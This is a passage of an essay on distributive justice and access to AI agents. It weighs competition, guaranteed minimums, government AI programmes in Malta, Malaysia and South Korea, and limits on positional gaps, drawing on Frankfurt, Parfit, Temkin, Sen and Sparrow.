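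Even large gains may not reach the people with the weakest access. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers. This is good evidence that new technology seldom benefits only its owners, but the estimate is an average and doesn't show which consumers gained. People who buy more gain more from lower prices, and firms pass on savings mainly when competitors force them to. An AI agent that halves a landlord's costs may do nothing for his tenants if they have nowhere else to live.

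The productivity argument also gives governments no direct reason to help the tenant in court. David's win moved money from his landlord to him without making the country richer. A state that paid for AI only where it raised output would train engineers before it helped tenants, and it might leave out retired people altogether. Bostrom allows that governments could fund some enhancements for social justice and solidarity, even without a spillover, but that argument no longer relies on shared gains.

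### Competition, open weights and easier entry

All three arguments favour competition, though for different reasons. It keeps any one company from controlling something that everyone needs, which was Nozick's worry about the water hole. It also pushes prices down and makes firms share their gains with customers. Competition authorities can help by blocking mergers between leading developers and stopping exclusive deals that keep chips from new firms. They could also require suppliers to let customers take their conversation history and settings elsewhere. Otherwise, someone whose agent has spent two years learning the details of her work may stay with it after the price goes up.

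Open-weight models could do for AI some of what generic drugs do for medicine. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable chips can run the model. Several companies can sell the same model and compete on price. Nobody can withdraw it from people who already have a copy, which removes one of the risks of renting access. Local developers can also adapt it to a language that the large companies have neglected.

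But the landlord can download the weights too, and he can afford to run more copies, so open weights do more to equalise the quality of the AI people can use than the amount. Developers need a way to pay for training models they give away, so a market may not supply many good ones unless governments or richer companies have their own reasons to fund them. Publishing the strongest models also raises safety questions, because a developer can't take the weights back.

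Some developers will refuse to publish, and Buchanan, Cole and Keohane propose a stronger remedy for slow-spreading innovations in general. A new international body, the Global Institute for Justice in Innovation, would keep a watchlist of innovations that spread too slowly because of monopoly pricing. It would warn the producer privately, then publicly, and as a last resort authorise particular countries to let other firms make the product for one to ten years. The original producer would be paid, since otherwise firms would have less reason to invent things for poor countries. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane expect the threat alone to lower most prices. For AI, a patent licence would not be enough. A rival drug maker can work from the published patent, but a rival AI company would need the secret weights. Handing those over is a much bigger demand, and once the weights had spread, it would be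 hard to limit the licence to ten years or one country.

Governments can also remove barriers they created. Bostrom and Roache (2009) observe in *Smart Policy* that people who want an enhancing drug often have to find an open-minded doctor to prescribe it, which favours the well informed and well connected. They also consider licences that would require users to show they understood the risks, and warn that these could exclude people with low cognitive capacity, who might have the most to gain. Rules about AI can have the same effect. If only a lawyer may give legal advice, a company may have to program its assistant to refuse a tenant's legal question, while the landlord's lawyers use the same model freely.

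Some rules support free exchange, however. Laura Mack relied on a promise from her landlord's agent and lost her home. A law that held landlords to their agents' promises would raise the cost of using AI, but even Nozick's view would allow it, since free exchange depends on people keeping their agreements. Competition can bring the price of an agent down to roughly what it costs to run, but no company can stay in business by selling far below that, so people who can't pay that much would still go without unless somebody else paid.

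## Second view: guarantee everyone an adequate minimum

Supporters of a guaranteed minimum think justice requires others to pay for the people whom competition leaves out. They can accept that a subscriber has a better AI agent than her neighbour, as long as he has enough AI to defend his home and take part in ordinary life. They disagree about whom to help first and where the duty to help ends.

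### Who comes first and where the guarantee stops

In "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987), Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters morally is that each person has enough, not that everyone has the same. Once everyone had enough, it would not matter that some people had more. Philosophers call this the sufficiency view. As one argument for it, he described ten people who each need five units of a medicine to survive when only forty units are available. If they shared it equally, each would get four units and all ten would die, but eight could be saved if they got five units each.

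A government with a small AI budget could face a similar choice between giving every tenant ten messages a day with a strong model, which might not be enough to prepare anyone's case, and giving full access to the few tenants with a hearing next month. Frankfurt's reasoning favours the tenants with hearings. It can also disadvantage the people who are worst off, because he denied that a small gain always matters more when it goes to somebody further below the line. A pensioner who has never used a computer might need weeks of coaching before an agent was useful to her. If the same money could bring five people like the neighbour up to the threshold, someone who counted only how many people had enough would help them instead.

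The priority view gives the pensioner's claim more weight, since it holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Derek Parfit compared badly-off people to people high on a mountain, who struggle to breathe and would struggle just as much if nobody lived lower down. The pensioner's claim likewise depends on how badly off she is, not on what the subscriber has. A large enough gain for the neighbour could still outweigh a small one for her. Because the view has no threshold, the neighbour still has a claim to further help after he gets a decent agent, though a weaker one. The government would also have to compare AI with everything else it could buy. If the pensioner's flat is cold, paying for heating may do her more good.

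John Rawls's theory of justice covers the distribution of primary goods, which *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) lists in his words as "rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth". Universal basic agency would add AI agents to the list. *Agentic Inequality* explains that everyone would be entitled to a good enough agent, "even if others can deploy more powerful or more numerous systems". The proposal therefore borrows Rawls's idea of primary goods but not his difference principle, which permits inequalities in income and wealth only if they work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off group. If that principle applied to agents, a landlord could run five hundred of them only if the arrangement that let him do so was also best for people like his poorest tenants. Universal basic agency requires only that those tenants have a good enough agent of their own.

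Amartya Sen objected that primary goods are the wrong thing to measure. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) explains his criticism that two people with equal resources can still be unequal in well-being if one lives under worse social and political conditions. Sen proposed measuring capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be. A tenant who can't read would need a voice interface, and perhaps a human helper, to get what her neighbour gets from a text chatbot. Another tenant might need no AI at all because she has a good tenants' union. Sen left it to public debate to decide which capabilities matter. Martha Nussbaum listed ten, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment, and argued that a just society brings every citizen up to a threshold in each. On her account, plenty of one capability doesn't make up for a shortage of another,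 so a government could not justify leaving tenants unable to defend themselves in court by giving them excellent AI tutors.

| View | Whom to help first | Where the guarantee stops |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (Frankfurt) | People whom help would lift over the threshold | At the threshold |
| Priority (Parfit) | The worst off, unless others would gain much more | Nowhere, though claims weaken as people become better off |
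| Universal basic agency | People without an effective agent | When everyone has a good enough agent |
| Capabilities (Nussbaum) | People below the threshold in any central capability | At the threshold for each capability |

The philosopher Paula Casal has pointed out that Frankfurt made two claims, first that it is important for people to have enough, and second that no further questions of distribution arise once they do. Most proposals for a minimum level of AI access need only the first claim. Someone can accept it and still object to positional harm above that minimum, which is the concern of the third view.

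### Precedents from drugs and brain devices

Dunlop and Savulescu (2014) applied these theories to people in the lower normal range of intelligence, who score too high on tests to count as intellectually disabled but low enough to find school, work and official forms difficult. A health service that pays only for treating disability does nothing for them. Dunlop and Savulescu argued that egalitarian, utilitarian and priority views all supported giving them safe cognitive enhancers. They also cited evidence that drugs such as modafinil tend to help people with the lowest starting scores most. Trials of AI tutors have not settled whether AI works the same way, but if it does, a guaranteed minimum would do a lot of good for little money. Either way, a government that offered AI help only to people with a medical diagnosis would leave out the same group.

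A campaign for "neurorights", led by the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, went further and proposed fair access to mental augmentation as one of five rights, which also include mental privacy and free will. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, and to require that technology respect people's physical and mental integrity. The amendment contains no right of access to augmentation. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, which makes brain-reading headsets, to delete the data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment.

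A court can enforce privacy by ordering a company to stop doing something, but to enforce fair access it would need to know which device people should have, who would pay and how much was enough. A legal right to AI would raise the same difficulty.

### Proposals for a minimum of AI

Google DeepMind's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), written when most assistants only answered questions, has a chapter on access. The chapter covers gaps between people using assistants of different quality and between users and non-users. Iason Gabriel, the report's lead author, had already set out a Rawlsian basis for such concerns in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Rawls's principles govern the basic structure of society, the main institutions that shape people's chances in life. Gabriel argued that AI now influences how those institutions work, so norms of justice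 apply to it there. The AI must be publicly justifiable, support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst off. These requirements apply most directly to an AI system that a tribunal or benefits office uses to reach decisions. They apply to the tenant's own assistant only if people need assistants to deal with such institutions.

Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, argue for a legal right of access to AI, which they note the European Union's AI Act doesn't provide. They compare AI to a public library: patents and copyrights expire, and libraries then make the works available to all, so companies that train AI on public knowledge should not restrict access to people who can pay. But lending a book uses hardly any electricity, and they expect AI's demand for energy to be hard to meet without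 harming future generations. They therefore want the right to come with limits on energy use.

The American proposals of 2026 measure access in tokens. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, argues in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* that falling prices alone won't close the gap in access to intelligence. Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, fears a society in which justice and opportunity go to whoever has the largest AI budget. His example is Maria, an imaginary restaurant owner in Texas whose landlord, insurer and main competitor all use AI against her, while she has a free chatbot that cuts her off after five exchanges.

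Frazier wants Congress to create an AI Access Fund. The Treasury would negotiate bulk prices with certified companies, and every American would get a monthly allowance to spend on any certified model. The money could come from a levy on the revenue of large frontier developers, or from the Universal Service Fund, which already supports broadband. Frazier rejects the "Universal Basic Compute" suggested by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman's plan would give each citizen a monthly share of one of OpenAI's own models, which Frazier argues would leave a single firm in control.

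His evidence that the allowance would help people like Maria is indirect. Legal representation reduces the likelihood of removal from the United States by 35 percentage points, but that figure concerns immigration cases and human lawyers, who also appear at the hearing. In a Stanford study, law professors preferred AI answers to complex legal questions over other professors' answers 75% of the time, but answering a question is only part of handling a case. It is also unclear how to measure the allowance. An allowance counted in tokens would cost very different amounts depending on the model, because frontier models cost more per token than small ones, while one counted in dollars would buy more or less help as prices changed. Either way, Congress would have to decide what Maria should be able to get done with it.

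### What governments have begun to provide

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership with Malta "to roll out ChatGPT Plus to all Maltese citizens". Residents aged 14 and over must finish three short courses and their assessments to get one year of either ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). In the first seven weeks, 15,839 people qualified. About four months later, in early November, about 50,000 people had applied and 32,000 had finished, the minister told parliament in a reply covered by Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. Those who had finished were about one in eighteen residents, based on the population of about 575,000 given in TechRadar's *OpenAI is giving everyone in this country free access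 to ChatGPT Plus*.

This is a good result compared with how few American households pay for AI, but it is a weak guarantee. A course probably attracts people who are already curious, and it may put off people with little schooling or time. A defender of the capability approach would still want something like it, because people need skill as well as a subscription. According to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026), AI feels like little more than a smarter search bar to the average person. The cost in Malta's case is also hard to judge, because the government refuses to publish the agreement, calling it commercially sensitive, and has offered only to let an opposition MP read it in confidence. When the free year ends, people who rely on the service will have to pay or lose it unless the government renews the offer.

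Malaysia has aimed its help at young adults. In July its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, promoted free AI subscriptions for 100,000 people aged 18 to 30, according to The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026). *100,000 lagi langganan AI percuma untuk anak muda* (Abd. Halim, 2026) reports that the government added 100,000 more in October after strong demand. Targeting young adults makes sense as workforce training, but it is harder to defend on a priority view, because age is a poor guide to how badly off someone is, and older people are often the ones who have never tried AI.

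South Korea plans the broadest scheme. Its free "AI for all" services are due to open on 15 December 2026, run by groups led by the telecoms firms SK Telecom and KT and the messaging company Kakao. The scheme covers all 52 million residents and runs through 2030 (Stan 2026, *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*). Besides a chatbot, it is to include agents that make reservations and payments for people who reach them by messenger, phone call or text message (Nam 2026, *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts*). Someone who can't use an app could therefore still use an agent.

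The quality of South Korea's public AI service is uncertain. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, told the cabinet that the technology would be almost 90% as good as some foreign companies' paid services, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). A day later, The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026) reported that he promised quality on a par with global companies. A tenant can learn little from such a percentage, because a model could match its rivals on everyday questions and fail at a long legal submission.

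Quantity may be a bigger problem. The government plans to give each operator 256 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, calculated that these could serve 18.4 million people a day if each person asked four questions and got 500-token answers from a medium-sized model. If each person instead had an agent that wrote 200,000 tokens a day, a hundred times as many, the same chips could serve only about 184,000 people, and all three operators together would reach about 1% of residents. The operators must add computing power of their own, but larger models would serve fewer people per chip. A free chatbot for a whole country looks affordable, but the government's plan for "one agent for every citizen" from 2027 would cost far more unless the agents did very little.

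The Korean scheme has aims besides justice. CNA's *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year* (2026) mentions both closing the digital divide and relying less on foreign platforms, and at least half of the AI models must be Korean. President Lee Jae-myung has suggested that users who share records of how they use AI could receive a "data dividend". The poorest users would have the most reason to accept, so they might end up with the least privacy.

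### Who owes the minimum, and to whom

Each of these governments provides for its own people, but a human right would cover everyone. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 says that everyone has a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, however, Iason Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh think a claim to a particular technology arises mainly when people need it to secure something more basic, such as health or a fair hearing. They give the example of the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. The alternatives often killed the mother, so women in difficult labour had about as strong a claim to the forceps as anyone could have to a technology.

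Gabriel and Kasirzadeh don't think AI has reached that point, because people can still secure their rights without it in many ordinary cases. This could change if AI becomes more important and widespread. O'Malley (2026), in *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, thinks it might. He pays $20 a month for ChatGPT, regularly uses up his allowance and finds the $100 plan hard to justify. He argues that if agents become as hard to live without as smartphones are now, people who can't buy computing power will suffer much more than he does.

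The necessity test may be too strict for some cases. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh allow that people can have a claim to a technology if it is the best feasible way to secure a right, even if it isn't the only way. In David's small rent dispute in London, AI was probably the best means he had of getting a fair hearing. His claim would be weaker in a city where free legal advice was easy to get, so a government could meet it by paying for advisers instead of AI.

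A claim of this kind ends once people's basic rights are secure, so it supports a floor but gives no reason to narrow the gap above it. The floor can rise, because what counts as a decent life depends partly on the available technology. If AI made much better health care and education possible, people could demand more under the same rights.

Whether the duty crosses borders depends partly on who holds it. On an institutionalist account, each state must protect its own residents first. If it can't or won't, the duty passes to richer countries or to whoever is best able to help, which for AI could include the companies that control the models. On an interactionist account, everyone has a duty directly, but people and firms may choose how to fulfil it, which can leave the neediest people waiting for help. The three countries OpenAI named in its Maltese announcement (Malta, Estonia and Greece)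 are all members of the European Union.

Buchanan, Cole and Keohane support international duties but do not claim that everyone in the world should have equal shares. They worry that slow diffusion can exclude people from work, leave them in extreme deprivation and expose them to domination. Their proposed institute would act for countries with little bargaining power, but its threat of compulsory licensing would do little for people who are offline, whose number Gabriel and Kasirzadeh put at two billion. An adequate minimum for those people would have to begin with electricity, an internet connection and a model that works in their language.

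Some people might rather have the money than access to AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that technology can avoid some of the problems of foreign aid, such as the conditions donors attach, and cite evidence that mobile phones improved incomes, education and public health in poor countries. This is a reason to include AI in aid, but it doesn't show that AI should come before clean water or vaccines.

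### Can a minimum keep up with the frontier?

Suppose a government guarantees everyone last year's best model. If the guarantee stays fixed at that model, it may soon be worth little. If it is updated as better models come out, its cost depends on what AI companies release, and it becomes a demand to limit the gap between the guaranteed model and the best one. In either case, critics can ask whether "enough" means anything.

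The same problem arose with internet connections. Wheeler, in *Don’t replace the digital divide with the “not good enough divide”*, warned against spending public money on second-class service because "what may be adequate for today is not adequate for tomorrow". The FCC raised its official definition of broadband from 4 megabits a second in 2010 to 25 in 2015, when Wheeler was chairman, and to 100 in 2024. Those two increases took fourteen years, whereas a minimum for AI might need one every year.

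Sen's work suggests why a rising minimum can still be coherent. What people need to be able to do may stay the same while the goods they need to do it change. Sen discussed Adam Smith's example of the linen shirt, which people needed to appear in public without shame in eighteenth-century Britain but not in ancient Greece or Rome. Similarly, a tenant should be able to get a fair hearing at a tribunal. Twenty years ago he could do that by patiently writing out his case himself, but in a few years he may need an AI agent.

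On this approach, the minimum depends on what schools, courts and employers expect, so it needn't rise just because a company releases a model that proves harder theorems. It does have to rise if a rent tribunal begins to expect every tenant to submit a table of comparable rents, or if employers start giving applicants tasks that are impossible without an AI agent. A government could check whether the minimum is adequate by having volunteers use the guaranteed service twice a year for ordinary tasks, such as appealing against a rent increase or applying for a job. If many of them failed, the government would have to improve the service or simplify the tasks.

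Institutions control part of the cost of an adequate minimum, because they set the expectations people must meet. A school can hold some exams without AI, and a benefits office can keep a telephone line and a short form. If the office closes the line and accepts only applications that AI agents can complete easily, it has created a need for agents and should pay to meet it.

The weakness of this reply is that expectations tend to follow the best-equipped people. An employer who receives excellent applications from subscribers may come to regard them as normal, and the guaranteed minimum would rise only after that had happened. People relying on the minimum would be worse off during each lag, and those who applied for jobs in that time would not be compensated when it rose. Expectations are also a poor guide to how much a person would benefit from AI in absolute terms. No institution expects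 the pensioner to understand her hospital letter, yet helping her to do so may be the best thing the service does. A sensible minimum would therefore cover some basic needs, such as health and safety, whether or not any institution expects people to use AI for them.

### Public service, voucher or subsidised subscription

*Agentic Inequality* leaves open whether governments should run their own agent or subsidise private ones. A public service can reach people whom companies neglect, and it can connect directly to government records, as South Korea's agents are meant to. But a government that must use domestic models may lag behind the frontier for years. It also has a conflict of interest whenever a citizen is in a dispute with it. A Korean agent may be very good at finding a benefit and applying for it, but if the office refuses the application, the applicant needs an agent that will tell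 her if the office is wrong, and she may doubt that the state's agent would.

Frazier's allowance works like a voucher and avoids much of that conflict, because Maria could pick a company as she picks a bank. She could also switch when a better model appeared, so the minimum could more easily keep up with the technology. Vouchers work less well for people who don't know what to choose. Only a few firms sell good agents, and they would have less reason to cut their prices if the government paid whatever they charged, so the Treasury would have to bargain hard. Strict certification would protect the leading firms, but loose certification would let in services that gave bad legal advice.

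A subsidised subscription, like Malta's, is the quickest to set up, because the product already exists. But it ties people to a supplier that can raise the price later. Malta let residents choose between two products, but they can't use the subsidy for any other. A government could at least announce what will happen after the free year well before it ends, so that people have time to switch.

Cash is the alternative to all three. It lets people use their own judgement, so a pensioner could spend it on heating. *The blind spot in AI distribution debates*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that people with an income may still lose the practical ability to start projects and solve problems if a few firms control the tools. Even so, for an American who already knows what a subscription offers, cash would work about as well as a voucher. It would do less for someone who has never heard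 of chatbots, and very little for someone if no company sells a good chatbot in their language.

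## Third view: limit the gap as well as raising the minimum

Supporters of a third view would limit the gap in access to AI as well as raise the minimum. Whether a government gave tenants an agent, a voucher or cash, a landlord could still run five hundred agents against a tenant who had one. They might restrict what the better-equipped side can use, or reduce what it can win by using it. They have to explain how making the landlord's AI worse could help the tenant.

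### The levelling-down objection

The best-known objection to closing gaps comes from Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995). It is aimed at people who believe it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others, whatever effects this has. Parfit calls them telic egalitarians. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be an improvement in at least one way, however it happens. Parfit imagines a natural disaster that destroys everything extra the better-off had and gives nothing to anyone else. A telic egalitarian must consider this disaster welcome in one way. Likewise, someone who thinks it bad in itself that some people can see and others can't must agree that blinding the sighted would be in one way better, even if it did nothing for the blind. A telic egalitarian would also have to see some good in a year-long AI outage that takes away the subscriber's agent and leaves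 her neighbour's free chatbot as it was.

Most egalitarians reply that they also care about things other than equality, so they would never blind anyone. Parfit had anticipated this reply. He objects that they must still see some good in levelling down, even if they would never recommend it. Parfit (2012) returned to the objection, arguing that we should reject a theory that makes implausible claims about what can make an outcome better, even if its overall verdicts are sensible.

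People who are troubled by this can move to the priority view, on which the outage is simply bad, or they can object to inequality only when it involves wrongdoing, as those Parfit calls deontic egalitarians do. If the wind scatters resources unevenly, deontic egalitarians may think that nobody has done wrong and nobody need correct it, but if we hand out the shares ourselves, we may owe people equal ones. They can also say that a worse-off person has a claim to be raised up but no claim that others be brought down. The deontic view suits AI fairly well, because companies and governments decide who can use which model. It also narrows the complaint, since Parfit notes that many views of this kind cover only members of one community, or only people who helped to produce the goods. Such views might not cover someone in Malawi who lacks the model that an American uses.

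Levelling down happens in practice. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes it in the methods engineers use to make AI systems treat groups alike. Many standard methods define fairness as equal performance. If a cancer-screening system misses more cancers in one group of patients than in another, it can meet that definition by missing more cancers in the better-served group, sometimes without helping the other group at all. The paper proposes "levelling up" instead, with a minimum standard for every group. Parfit's objection to levelling down seems hard to answer for absolute benefits such as finding a tumour early.

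### Temkin's defence of equality

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, the philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, because it is unfair. Other people find this conclusion absurd. Temkin wouldn't blind anybody, since "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some."

Temkin thinks the objection gets most of its force from a principle he calls the Slogan, which holds that one situation cannot be worse or better than another in any respect unless it is worse or better for somebody. If that were true, equality could have no value of its own. Temkin offers counterexamples. Suppose one generation has children at once and uses up natural resources, when it could have saved the resources and had children a few years later. Its children are worse off than the later children would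 have been. But they are different children, who would otherwise never have existed, so the policy is bad without being worse for anyone. Or suppose that in the afterlife the worst murderers are happier than the saints. Many people would call that bad even if the saints never found out.

Holders of the priority view can't comfortably rely on the Slogan either, because they too judge outcomes by something besides how much people gain. They think it better to give a benefit to a badly-off person than the same benefit to a well-off one.

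Parfit and Temkin disagree about how much this proves. Parfit also doubted the general principle, but he thought the objection was stronger than the principle and didn't need its support. Someone can find it incredible that an outage is in any way good without having a theory about why. Parfit concluded that the objection had great force but was not decisive. Temkin shows that the objection isn't a proof, but that probably won't change the minds of readers who see nothing good in the outage.

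Temkin's own objection is also limited to inequalities that people neither chose nor deserve. He would see nothing unfair about an American who could easily pay for a subscription going without one because she has no interest in chatbots. Even where he does see unfairness, it would be a weak reason to give a subscriber for taking away her agent if nobody else would be better off.

### How a limit can help the people with least

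Brighouse and Swift give a reason to limit some gaps even if equality has no value in itself. According to the abstract of their paper, reproduced in Brighouse's blog post *More on Positional Goods* (2004), a positional good's absolute value depends on its owner's place in the distribution. If other applicants have had less interview practice, an applicant's own practice is more likely to win him the job, and having the job makes him better off in absolute terms. Limiting the others' practice therefore isn't levelling down, because somebody gains from it. Cass describes this as a rejoinder to people who favour priority or sufficiency over equality, since it gives them a reason of their own to reduce inequalities in some goods.

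Brighouse and Swift add that economic growth can't gradually rescue the people at the bottom, in a passage that Christopher Freiman quotes in *Priority and Position*. When a good is purely positional, some people can have more of its value only if others have less. If every applicant gets twice as much practice, for example, their ranking stays the same.

Rawls's difference principle leads to a similar result, at least as Parfit reads it. Rawls sometimes wrote that an inequality is unjust if it harms the worst-off group, and sometimes that it is unjust unless it benefits them. The two versions are equivalent when any change for one group also changes the position of the others. They differ when a rich person's gain leaves poor people where they were, as when a subscriber gets help with her own hospital letters. Parfit thought that Rawls's main arguments supported the first, milder version,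 which would permit that help. It would not permit an arrangement that let subscribers beat poorer people to jobs, unless the poorer people gained more from it in some other way.

### A prize worth 100

Suppose A and B compete for a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning is their own performance divided by their combined performance. If they perform equally well, each wins 50 on average. Now A gets an AI that triples A's performance. A's chance of winning rises to 3/(3 + 1), so A wins 75 on average and B wins 25. The AI has shifted 25 in expected winnings from B to A without increasing the prize.

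B may also gain from A's AI, for example by buying a product that A uses it to make. B is better off with A augmented only if such spillovers are worth more than 25. More generally, for a prize V and an AI that multiplies A's performance by k, the spillovers must exceed V(1/2 − 1/(1 + k)), where 1/2 is B's chance of winning before A had the AI and 1/(1 + k) is B's chance afterwards. With a prize of 100, this threshold is about 17 for k = 2 and about 41 for k = 10. It never goes above 50, because B's expected winnings were only 50 before A had the AI.

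The result depends on the weaker performer still having a chance of winning the contest. If the better performance always won, B would lose the full 50 even if A's advantage were tiny. Experiments with negotiating agents have begun to show how large k is in real disputes.

Now suppose the AI costs 20 and also gives its owner an absolute benefit, such as learning something useful while preparing. The table shows what A and B can each expect after paying for the AI.

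| Who buys the AI | If its absolute benefit is 5 | If its absolute benefit is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | A 50, B 50 | A 50, B 50 |
| Only A | A 60, B 25 | A 85, B 25 |
| Both | A 35, B 35 | A 60, B 60 |

When the absolute benefit is small, A and B each gain 10 by buying the AI, whether or not the other has it. So both buy, and each ends up with 35 instead of the 50 they would have had if neither had bought. This happens whenever the price is higher than the absolute benefit but low enough to make buying worthwhile for each of them. A rule against using the AI would make both better off, so it would not be levelling down. If only A can afford the AI, A loses 10 under the rule and B gains 25. Someone who cared only about the total would support the rule, and someone who held the priority view would support it more strongly.

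When the absolute benefit is large, a ban takes 35 from A and gives B only 25. The priority view might still favour it, because B is much worse off. But it would be better to get the AI to B as well, leaving each of them with 60. If B couldn't pay, the government could pay the 20 and still do more good than it would with a ban. In *Distributive justice, equality and the enhancement of human cognition*, Walsh (2020) similarly asks whether distributive justice gives us grounds to reject cognitive-enhancing drugs or requires us to use them. In this example, the answer depends on how the absolute benefit compares with the price.

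### Freiman's objections

Drawing on Brighouse and Swift, Freiman argues that a good is positional only if increasing its total supply can't improve the condition of the worse-off without changing their rank. AI as a whole is not positional by this test. If everyone's assistant improves, a tenant understands his lease better, even though his landlord's assistant has improved as much. Supporters of limits can reply that the test should apply to particular uses of AI, some of which are positional, but this would not justify limiting AI in general.

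In *Poverty, Partiality, and the Purchase of Expensive Education*, Freiman argues against capping what parents may spend on schooling. Rich parents would still want to favour their own children under a cap, and he thinks that letting them spend freely on schooling brings more spillovers to poorer children than an equalised system would. Limits on AI could fail in the same way. A firm that could not spend more on AI agents might spend the money on lawyers or lobbyists instead, which would not benefit its customers.

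The prize example gives Freiman some support. B can't lose more than half the prize, however powerful A's AI becomes, but B's gains from spillovers have no such limit. If the AI helps A's firm find a treatment for B's illness, B may lose the job and still be far better off. One person's AI will rarely do that much for one rival, but B also receives spillovers from millions of people whom B never competes with. An economy-wide cap would put all these spillovers at risk.

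However, the people who benefit from the spillovers may not be the people who lose the contests. Repeated job rejections can do lasting damage that slightly cheaper goods won't repair. Limiting AI use within a single contest also sacrifices very little, because hardly anyone else benefits when an applicant gives better interview answers. The argument from positional goods is therefore much stronger for rules about particular contests than for rules about AI in general.

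### Can anyone escape the rat race by updating?

A and B buy their AI once. In the "enhanced rat race" that Sparrow describes, better enhancements keep coming out, but people can't replace the ones they have, because these are changes to embryos or implants that work only if surgeons fit them while the brain is still adaptable. Each cohort would enter adult life with the best abilities then available and spend decades competing with younger people who had better ones. People are now near their peak relative to others for perhaps 20 or 30 years, and Sparrow thinks this could shrink to two or three years in their early twenties. They would work furiously during those years, and might later regret that they hadn't waited for the next version.

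This can happen even if nobody is trying to outdo anyone else. Someone who gets a better memory purely for its own sake will still lose out to people with even better memories. Each person has good reason to accept the enhancement when others have it, yet everyone might prefer that nobody could get it. Sparrow concludes that governments might reasonably prohibit some enhancements that people can't update.

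He also writes that if people could simply update, they would have no need to fear becoming obsolete. Much of AI can be updated this way. A sixty-year-old and a twenty-year-old can start using the same new model on the same day, since neither has an older one implanted. When they were born therefore doesn't determine who falls behind.

Sparrow observes that in consumer electronics the price of any given feature falls while the price of the newest equipment stays roughly constant, so some people may be able to afford the best equipment once and never again. AI users could be in a similar rat race, with richer users overtaking poorer ones instead of younger people overtaking older ones.

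Users' skills can also go out of date. A consultant may spend two years learning to direct one kind of agent and find that the skill is useless with its successor. Sparrow describes a person who never learns to read because an implant gives direct access to the internet, and who is worse off than an unenhanced person when the manufacturer goes out of business. A tenant who has never written a formal letter without AI would have a milder version of the same problem if the supplier closed his account.

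Sparrow's remedy is harder to apply to software. A government can control implants by regulating the surgeons who fit them, but people can open an AI account by themselves. Regulators could make rules for the few companies that run frontier models, but they would have little control over open-weight models on private computers. A ban would also take away the explanations of leases and hospital letters that poorer users value most.

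### What exams and competitions are for

Some people would object to AI in a contest even if everybody had it, because they think a winner who relied on it doesn't deserve the prize. In *Enhancement and desert*, Douglas (2018) tests this idea on biomedical enhancements and distinguishes being entitled to something from being worthy of it. A thoroughly bad person with the winning lottery ticket is entitled to the money but may not be worthy of it.

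One argument that enhanced people deserve their success less is that enhancement makes it too easy. Douglas replies that extra effort earns credit only if there was some reason to make it. Suppose a scientist asks a colleague to put bugs in her software and then makes the same discovery as a rival whose software works. Douglas doesn't think the needless trouble makes her more deserving than the rival. If there is a reason for the effort, as in a race meant to test effort, that reason already counts against the enhancement, and the appeal to desert adds little.

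Another argument is that some credit belongs to whoever designed the enhancement. Douglas answers that responsibility isn't a fixed quantity to share out. If three people rob a shop together, each is more than a third as responsible as someone who robs a shop alone. He suggests that people may keep full responsibility if they keep executive control, meaning they decide how to use the help they have. A Formula One driver who helped choose the new technology in his car could take full credit for winning.

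Douglas makes an exception for enhancements that greatly reduce what the person contributes. He expects these to be rare among drugs and similar interventions, but AI agents may often fall into this group. An applicant who asks a model to criticise her covering letter still has executive control, but she has very little if she tells an agent to apply for two hundred jobs overnight. Whether this loss of control matters depends on the purpose of the activity. Roller skates defeat the purpose of running a marathon, but the purpose of landing an airliner is to get everyone down safely, so passengers have no reason to prefer a pilot who does it without help.

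Public attitudes to cognitive-enhancing drugs fit this fairly well. In *Why is Cognitive Enhancement Deemed Unacceptable?*, Faber, Savulescu and Douglas (2016) asked 94 Americans who had never taken such drugs about Alex, a student who takes prescription "smart pills" before his exams. About 59% thought taking drugs to become smarter was unacceptable, and about 60% thought Alex's conduct was unfair. Half thought he would deserve praise for doing well, and only a third thought he would not. Judgements of unfairness alone accounted for about 36% of the variation in how unacceptable people found the drugs. Adding their views on desert, and on whether the achievement would be hollow, raised this only to 39%.

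The sample was small, and these are correlations, so people may have called the pills unfair because they already disapproved of them. Alex was also taking medicine meant for sick people, which using a chatbot does not involve. The description of his drug use did not make clear whether his classmates could get the pills too. If participants had been told that they could, some might have stopped objecting, and others might have objected anyway because exams are supposed to measure something else.

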